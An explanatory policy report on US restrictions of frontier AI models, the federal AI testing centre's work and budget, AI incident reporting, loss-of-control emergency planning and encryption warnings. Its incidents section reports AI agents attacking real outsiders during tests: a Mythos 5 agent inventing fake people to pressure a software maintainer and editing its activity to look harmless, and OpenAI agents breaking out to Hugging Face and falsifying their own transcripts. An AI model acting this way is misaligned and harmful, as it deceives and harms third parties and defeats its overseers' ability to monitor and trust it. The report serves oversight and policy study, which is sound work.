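On 24 June, while Fable was still offline, Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about GPT-5.6. He wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

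OpenAI's own results partly support this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much text. When OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete one on its own.

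OpenAI began a limited release of its new models on 26 June. It sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but its executives said they could not share details of how the White House was making its decisions (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). OpenAI wrote that it did not want this arrangement to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The company accepted the arrangement because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks.

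The testing centre ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July. A White House official objected to the wording, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were up to the companies.

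| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | National Cyber Director's office and White House science office |
| Legal force | A licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | None |
| Immediate effect | Both models offline for everyone | Access for a small group of partners |
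| Federal testing | Before the launch, and again during the talks | Previews before the launch, further tests during the limited release |
| Time until broad release | 19 days after the shutdown, for Fable 5 | 13 days after the limited release began |

The request was a much better way to handle a model like this than the Anthropic order. It came before anyone depended on GPT-5.6, so no hospital lost a tool it was using, and federal staff could test the model while the partners worked with it. But OpenAI was under pressure to agree, because it knew its main rival had been offline for two weeks. Nobody has reported an explicit threat. OpenAI might well have accepted some limits anyway, since a source told Axios that it had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic order.

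### Licensing in practice

Many people concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system for frontier models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* made this claim the day after the order. Timothy Lee wrote on 29 June that the GPT-5.6 limits showed Anthropic was not a special case (*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026)). The critics came from across the political spectrum. The Cato Institute called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise", and the progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the later framework as "voluntary" in name only.

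For Anthropic, the claim was close to literally true, since Commerce required a licence and threatened penalties. For other companies, whether it was true depends on whether they could safely say no. An administration official told Axios in June that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the president's order. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's position that releases are up to the companies.

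The government's records raise a similar doubt, because the first withheld message about partners cleared for early access is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and Lutnick's letter on Mythos 5.

Defenders of the administration can point out that both restrictions ended within three weeks, and that Sacks said officials had imposed the order on Anthropic reluctantly and wanted Fable back on the market. Is-informed letters are also an established tool, and Kessler maintained that the bureau had followed the correct procedure. The defenders' most persuasive argument is that if a model can break into government networks within hours, a few weeks' delay is well worth the chance to repair those networks first.

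That last argument would justify a delay only if the model posed the danger and agencies used the time. The public evidence on the jailbreak does not show that the model posed this danger, and agencies have not said what they fixed between 12 and 30 June. The argument is stronger for GPT-5.6, because the delay did less harm and the testing centre was examining the model throughout.

The arrangement also lacks the features that make licensing tolerable to companies. Anthropic had no published standard for how good its safeguards had to be, and neither company had a deadline for an answer or a clear way to appeal. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released a letter in which House members asked Commerce to explain its legal authority and how it had evaluated the model. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through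 private letters to individual companies.

Anthropic does not object to licensing as such. Two days before the order, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the order on Anthropic's "ridiculous fear mongering". The company's warnings surely made officials more willing to believe the worst about Fable, but they do not explain why officials let the launch go ahead on 9 June and then treated the model as an emergency three days later.

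Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic had given officials advance notice and let them test the model, but it still received an order after Amazon called. OpenAI also shared its plans early and received a request instead. These cases could lead a company with a worrying test result to contact the government sooner or to put less in writing.

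## The federal AI testing centre and its missing legal mandate

The Commerce Department's testing centre examined Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before the public could use them, but it played only a small part in the decisions to restrict them. No statute establishes the centre, so the commerce secretary and the White House control its name, its leadership and what it may publish, all of which changed in 2026.

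### From the AI Safety Institute to "Super Intelligence"

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The centre took on more research into foreign AI, but two people familiar with it told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models just as it had under President Biden.

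The second renaming followed an executive order that told the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026, and by 12 October news agencies were using the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The renaming does not seem to have changed the centre's tasks.

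### The agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often give the centre a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and a test of the public version would record only the refusal. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

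Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they also comment on the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts the centre convenes from across government. The taskforce lets specialists in different dangers discuss the same results, but it cannot make their agencies act on them.

By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It had published only a handful, so most of its work was out of public view even before the halt in June. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can end one, or give the testers only a few days with a model, without breaking any law.

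### How the centre tests a model

The centre's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) shows how an evaluation works. The testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers, so their results might differ from those of someone using Z.ai's online service. To check that they had set it up properly, they first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

They accessed the American models through the companies' online services. They measured capability on versions without outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and measured safeguards on the public versions.

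For the hacking and programming tests, the testers put each model in a simple software loop where it could run commands, read the results and try again. In ExploitBench, a public test, the model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. It then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. The testers score 16 possible achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes, across 41 flaws. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

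| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but not at hacking puzzles, which fits Epoch AI's view that it was particularly strong at exploitation. The models now score about the same on the science questions.

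To combine results from different tests, the centre borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and finds the values that best fit all the results under this formula:

P(model *i* solves task *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The centre's charts adjust this scale so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has about a 91% chance, or odds of ten to one in its favour. The method lets the testers compare models that took different sets of tests. By this measure GLM-5.2's hacking skills matched those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

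An independent test is most useful when a developer rates its own model generously. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark that the centre wrote.

The scores are approximate. GLM-5.2 got 21.4% on ExploitBench in this report and 24% in a joint test with Britain later in July, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is more capable. The testers also limited how much text each model could process per task. An attacker with more money and better software might get better results from the same model, so a low score does not prove that a model is harmless.

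The safeguard results need to be interpreted even more carefully. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused to work on the ten exploit-building tasks, which did not mention a malicious purpose. The biology test measured whether a model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct.

Testing quickly also limits what the centre can learn. It finished the GLM-5.2 tests 22 days after the model's release and published the results nine days later, according to CAISI (2026). The joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out a week after that model's launch, before its weights were public. But it used fewer tests, and its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

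The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also used a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in an attack route. The test therefore shows that Kimi K3 can compromise a small, badly protected network once it has initial access, but not how it would perform against a well-defended one.

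### The centre's budget

The centre has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest comes from a federal technology fund's $10 million loan, which is spread over two years. Reports that give the budget as $10 million leave out the loan.

The president asked Congress for $27 million for the centre for 2027. Of this, $11 million would continue existing work and $16 million would pay for faster tests of frontier models, more work on Chinese models and studies of AI progress. The administration prepared the request before Mythos. The $27 million is part of the $173 million that NIST requested for all its work on critical and emerging technologies, and people sometimes confuse the two figures.

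The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of doing everything the AI Action Plan asks of the centre. A limited centre, able to run basic tests and write basic standards, would need $26 million a year, close to the president's request. A fully equipped one would need up to $84 million.

The larger figure starts with four groups of tasks that add up to $52 million. The institute then adds support staff, a 10% allowance for overheads, and outside contracts and computing at 10% and 8% of the total so far. Its summary does not state the cost of support staff, so the amounts in the second half of this table are approximate, worked out backwards from the percentages.

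| Part of the estimate | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Following the field and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Leadership and support staff | about 12.7 |
| Overheads | about 6.5 |
| Outside contracts | about 7.1 |
| Computing | about 5.7 |
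| **Total** | **84** |

The institute assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, or 1.8 times a top civil service salary of $195,200. At that rate, the staff costs in the table would cover about 185 people. Nearly every other cost is a percentage of staff costs, so the estimate depends mainly on how many people the institute thinks the centre needs. It made that judgement after talking to evaluation organisations and looking at similar bodies, including Britain's.

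Some of the assumptions look generous. The institute describes six to ten technical staff for each support worker, but the $84 million total implies about four. The stated ratios would lower the total to between $74 million and $79 million.

Other estimates look too low. The institute expects a set of tests to run for many years before it needs major updates. But the centre used Cybench and MMLU-Pro to compare DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025, and by July 2026 it was calling both benchmarks "historical". The computing budget may also be too small for long tests of AI agents. If computing came to 30% instead of 8%, the total would be about $100 million.

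The institute's weakest argument is that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. Testing a model doesn't cost more because the government doing it is larger. But $84 million is a reasonable rough figure for the tasks in the plan, and the administration could provide some of it without waiting for Congress, because about 70% of NIST's roughly $1.1 billion main research account is flexible.

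### Three directors in four months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the centre's director on Monday 20 April 2026. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report in which unnamed sources said the White House pushed him out that Thursday because of his time at Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction. It replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term.

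Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. He was still doing both jobs in early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

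In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna wrote that the White House ousted both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026). The evidence supports this for Burns, but the Axios article that the letter cites on Fall says Fall resigned.

Between the two departures, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation. The removal did not itself end the agreements, and the centre went on testing, but outsiders lost an official account of what the companies had agreed to.

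### What stopped in June

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Order 14409. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid worries that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to continue testing internally.

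Three weeks later Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, asking them to let the centre publish its research where possible. Budd supported the NSA's new role but argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

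In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That claim is too broad, because NIST lists several items dated after the reported halt.

| Kind of work | Before the halt | After the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and security of Chinese models | Reports on DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking | GLM-5.2 on 17 July, Kimi K3 on 23 July, GLM-5.3 later |
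| Chinese propaganda and censorship | Included in the 2025 DeepSeek report | Absent from the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports |
| Separate reports on American models | Joint report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 | None listed, though the GLM-5.2 report includes American scores |
| General guidance | Papers on measuring AI systems | Practices for handling incidents, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps users do harmful tasks |

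If the halt covered every model report, it lasted little more than five weeks. The centre seems to have stopped publishing separate reports on American models long before the halt, so the June instruction can't be the original cause. Officials evidently did not regard all results on American models as secret, since the GLM-5.2 report includes hacking scores for Mythos Preview.

The clearest change is the absence of work on Chinese propaganda, an omission Khanna also raised. The AI Action Plan had explicitly called for this work, but required the centre to publish only "as appropriate". The omission has an innocent explanation for Kimi K3, because the way the model was hosted allowed only a few cyber tests. The GLM-5.2 report covers many more subjects and gives no reason for leaving propaganda out.

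The public still can't learn what the centre found in Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6, apart from Anthropic's summary of the centre's view of Fable's safeguards. Transformer pointed out that the three models' system cards, in which the developers describe their own tests, list several weaknesses found by Britain's AISI but none found by the American centre. The centre may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately. Outsiders can't judge the quality of its work unless the findings are published.

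### Authority or politics?

The centre seems to have tested Fable days before the shutdown, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But the officials involved in the White House debate over its response included Lutnick, Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Kessler, the head of the export control bureau. Fall began technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

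The centre's lack of legal authority is an obvious explanation for its small role. No rule required Kessler's bureau to consult the centre before sending the letter.

But influence in June did not closely follow legal authority. Bessent does not oversee AI testing, yet Amazon took its concerns to him, and he and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that companies and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent, and that Wiles had taken his worries about Mythos seriously. It also describes a feud in which Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough.

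Relations with Anthropic mattered too. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking complained that the company and the government "just speak in different languages". A testing centre with more legal power would have been drawn into the same disputes.

Politics is therefore the better explanation for why officials made little use of the centre's findings, though the lack of a statute made those findings easy to ignore. A law could require Commerce to obtain the centre's assessment before restricting a model, and to publish a summary afterwards. Officials could still disagree with the testers, but they would have to do so publicly.

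A statute would do less to protect the director or the staff. CISA has a statutory mandate, yet it lost about a third of its workforce and waited nine weeks for Mythos. Transformer is probably right that writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish and easier to recruit for, but a law would not make a president trust the centre's advice.

### The case for moving closer to the White House

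In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, cites a White House official who blamed coordination problems with Commerce. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, Cairncross already had a role there when he helped to halt its reports, and Commerce had been willing to share control of the centre with the White House.

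The arrangement may have been less formal in practice. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The administration has a good argument for closer ties. The centre is part of a standards agency inside a large department, some distance from the people who decide what to do about a dangerous model. In June its experts explained technical details after others had made the main decision. If they had worked beside Cairncross, they might have explained before the letter went out that weaker models could find the same flaws. Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

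Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass it or a favoured company, though no public evidence shows that it has. The White House negotiates with the companies whose models the centre tests, and the centre publishes no separate reports on those models. If an official asked the staff to soften a finding, no outsider could compare the original with the final version.

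Officials can coordinate more closely without informal reporting lines. The three officials could brief the White House every day while the centre's director signed each assessment and kept a dated copy for Congress or an inspector general. That would give decision-makers the quick advice they want and leave a record of what the testers told them. The administration could set this up without a new law, though a later administration could drop it just as easily.

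## AI agents that attacked real systems: incident reporting and emergency plans

In late July 2026, AI agents in a British government test of hacking skills tried to attack real people and organisations, although nobody had told them to. The attempts failed, and the public learned of them because the testers chose to publish an account. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that summer.

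### The British test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure AI models' hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff set seven models a challenge on these networks and ran it 122 times. They gave the agents internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

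In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against outsiders, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

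By these figures, Mythos 5 targeted outsiders in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These rates poorly predict how often the models would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when an alert showed unusual data leaving a test machine. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody was watching the agents as they worked. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute then told GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and helped it clean up and notify the users involved. It published its account of the incident on 4 August. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos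 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI found no resulting harm and partly blamed its own test. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, and no prompt told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

In August the institute could not tell whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. The model may have mistaken the internet for part of a fictional test, and the evidence the institute had analysed by then was mixed. The institute had also seen only a few such events, all under unusual conditions, so it could not say how likely the behaviour was outside testing.

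Anthropic judged the incident more harshly over time. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In its October assessment, it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anthropic had reported three other incidents on 30 July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a mistake in an outside company's test setup connected them to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so these incidents are weaker evidence of bad intent than the British one. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, eight weeks of access to transcripts and staff for an investigation.

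OpenAI's July break-out, which reached Hugging Face, was much larger. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were involved, of which 700 took part in the attack. Some of them falsified the transcripts of their own work.

### Who had to be told

No federal AI law requires developers to report incidents like these. In December 2025, the Future Society, a nonprofit, was still asking for a national database of AI incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

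California has a reporting law, SB 53, but its thresholds are high. According to LawAI, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A third category requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face attack may have met none of these conditions. The British case very probably met none either, because the agent deceived a stranger, not its developer, and nobody was hurt.

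The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face attack, but whether the act required it to do so is debatable. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and "property" probably means physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

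The act also applies mainly to models on the European market, and the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and its public release on 9 July gave OpenAI a clearer reason to report the incident.

LawAI points out that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. If one company can reasonably interpret the same duty as requiring a report or not requiring one, European officials cannot count on hearing about the next incident. The act lets European regulators share what they learn with American officials, who therefore depend partly on the same reports.

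### Who could investigate

No American body has a power designed for investigating AI incidents. California's emergency office receives reports under SB 53, but the law does not let it order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. A developer only has to say when the incident happened, why it counts under the law and whether the model was being used internally, and briefly describe the incident.

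Officials could use more general powers. Prosecutors can demand records in a criminal case, and LawAI sees a plausible argument for applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But prosecutors would have to persuade a court that a company is responsible for an intrusion that none of its staff intended. The president could also order another survey of developers under the Defense Production Act, though that power is meant for assessing industrial capacity, not explaining accidents.

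The organizations that ran the tests investigated the incidents themselves or chose the reviewers who did. AISI and Anthropic were both unusually open about what went wrong. A less open company could have withheld its logs, and a federal agency could have asked for them only as part of a criminal investigation.

### The October guidance

On 16 October the testing centre, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling such incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The guidance is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The table compares the practices with what happened at AISI, which had no such guidance in July.

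| Stage | Practices | The British test |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond | Agents had open internet access |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitoring itself | General security monitoring raised an alert on the fourth day |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; stop the activity | Staff ended all runs within an hour and reviewed all 122 |
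| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | AISI began building tighter network controls and live monitoring |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public | AISI told GitHub and others affected, and published a week after the alert |

AISI did well once the alert came. Its weaknesses were in the first two stages, where the guidance would have helped most.

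The most useful part of the document may be its definition of a "control incident", which is when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The British case fits, even though AISI never told its agents to leave outsiders alone. The definition does not require harm. In May, NIST had used a working definition of AI-induced incidents that required the system to have "caused harm", which would have excluded the British case.

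All ten practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government. NIST had been working on the subject before the summer, in response to the AI Action Plan, and held a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, lists the remaining work, such as sharing information about incidents and deciding who is responsible when one company builds a model and another runs it.

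The guidance matters for the government's own testers too. The American centre also tests models with reduced safeguards, and a standing evaluation mandate would mean more of these tests, so Congress would be wise to attach containment rules to any mandate.

### The case for a duty to report

LawAI argues that voluntary reporting has already failed. At an event in Washington on 24 August, its managing director for US law, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory reporting "with the ability to investigate serious incidents" (LawAI, 2026).

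LawAI worked out the details in its advice to California, where the governor has ordered officials to recommend a better definition of a reportable incident. It wants the law to list events that a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, and to require developers to report them even if no one is harmed. Developers would also have to report near misses. The duty would cover all of a company's general-purpose models, including unreleased ones and those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the current threshold.

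Under the proposal, the state's emergency office could demand records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate, examine the system with outside experts, and publish what it finds. Companies would have to keep the evidence for five years. The office could also send confidential alerts to other developers whose systems have the same weakness, which current law does not allow.

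An earlier paper, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), goes further in some respects. Each developer would write a "national security case" for a model before releasing it, and anything that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. The developer would then have 24 hours to notify a government agency. This definition could cover unforeseen dangers, but it is easier to evade than LawAI's list of events because a company could narrow its duty to report by making few claims.

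The main risk of compulsory reporting is that it makes companies more guarded. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and an agency without regulatory powers to run the system as important. Companies may tell an agency more if it cannot punish them. Aviation deals with this problem by protecting people from sanctions when they report incidents, and LawAI suggests that Europe could adopt a milder version. American developers have a particular reason for caution, since Anthropic cooperated with federal testers and still came under the export-control order in June.

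Even so, the case for a reporting duty is strong. The British attack failed because a maintainer was careful, and other projects could have prepared for the same trick only if someone had told them about it. The incidents of 2026 became public because organisations chose to disclose them, and nobody outside those organisations knows how many other incidents there were.

### Emergency plans

Researchers had considered much worse incidents before the summer of 2026. Wasil and colleagues began their 2024 paper with a scenario in which a company's AI speeds up its own research tenfold. The safety team asks for a pause, the leadership refuses because it fears a less careful rival, and the system eventually escapes control. In the second scenario, the developer does pause, but a foreign government steals the weights and carries on without safeguards. In the third, a company releases a model's weights,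 and within months someone finds a cheap way around its safeguards against helping people make biological weapons.

For each scenario, the authors asked how officials would find out, who would pass the warning up, and what the government could do. They found gaps at every step. Even while Executive Order 14110 was in force, a company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test did not have to report it. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why an AI that is good at AI research is a security problem. The authors recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained experts, and government inspectors inside the companies, as there are at nuclear plants.

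RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report found no agreement on the warning signs of loss of control and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. It recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting.

RAND also tested how people might make decisions in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that no one knew who was behind it. In the second half,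 set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if it had attacked, but wanted its help to lock down networks if the agents were acting alone, and they could hardly do both at once. Every group wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but doubted that the government could, since private companies own most of them and nobody had a list of what to disconnect first. Some measures, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, made sense whoever was to blame.

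The exercise cannot show how likely such a crisis is, because its designers assumed one would happen. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts, and one group included only one current or former official. But the attribution problem is realistic. In the British case, the maintainer faced what looked like several people, but behind them was one agent working on a test for an allied government.

Some of the gaps have narrowed. The testing centre now examines many models before release and discusses the results with experts from other agencies. The October guidance supplies a shared definition of a control incident, which Somani and colleagues had found missing. Order 14409 put particular agencies in charge of judging models' cyber skills, although the Super Intelligence Force has since made it less clear who leads overall. RAND's team has run 52 exercises with nine scenarios, which gave some officials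 practice. These exercises are tabletop discussions, so they cannot show whether an emergency contact answers the phone or a shutdown order works, and they do not replace the government drills that Wasil and colleagues wanted.

Reporting has gone backwards. Since the revocation of Order 14110, developers need not send the federal government even the results of formal safety tests.

Wasil and colleagues also wanted the government to halt work on a runaway system within 48 hours, but it is still doubtful that the government has the power to do so. The June letter to Anthropic took two models away from customers within hours, but it worked by restricting foreigners' access, so it would not have stopped the company's American staff from running a dangerous model on their own machines, which is how the first scenario begins. Some bills in Congress would create an emergency shutdown power.

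## The December 2026 warnings about encryption

On 2 December 2026 three federal agencies announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption in use today. No law required the companies to tell the government, but they had done so voluntarily. The government already had replacement algorithms, agencies responsible for introducing them, and deadlines, whereas in the spring the White House had to improvise its response to Mythos.

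### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto mentions bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids among the things encryption protects.

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a key even if strangers are listening. It uses mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one widely used system, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into the two primes multiplied to make it. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer can easily add a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, but an attacker who sees the result can't easily work out the number. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which prove, for example, that a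 software update comes from its maker.

A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one yet, but governments are preparing by moving to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on different mathematics. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

Replacing current encryption is urgent even though the machines that could break it don't exist yet, because an attacker can store data now and read it later. Suppose a foreign intelligence service records an embassy's encrypted messages in 2026 and learns to break the encryption in 2032. It can then read everything it saved, and an upgrade in 2031 would protect only the messages sent after it. Digital signatures can wait a little longer, since a forged signature is useful only while people still trust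 the old key.

### Anthropic's lattice results

On 30 November Anthropic published mathematical results that its unreleased Claude models had found about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA are secure only if certain problems about such grids are hard to solve. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys smaller and calculations faster. Anthropic's main result was a new quantum attack that exploits these patterns.

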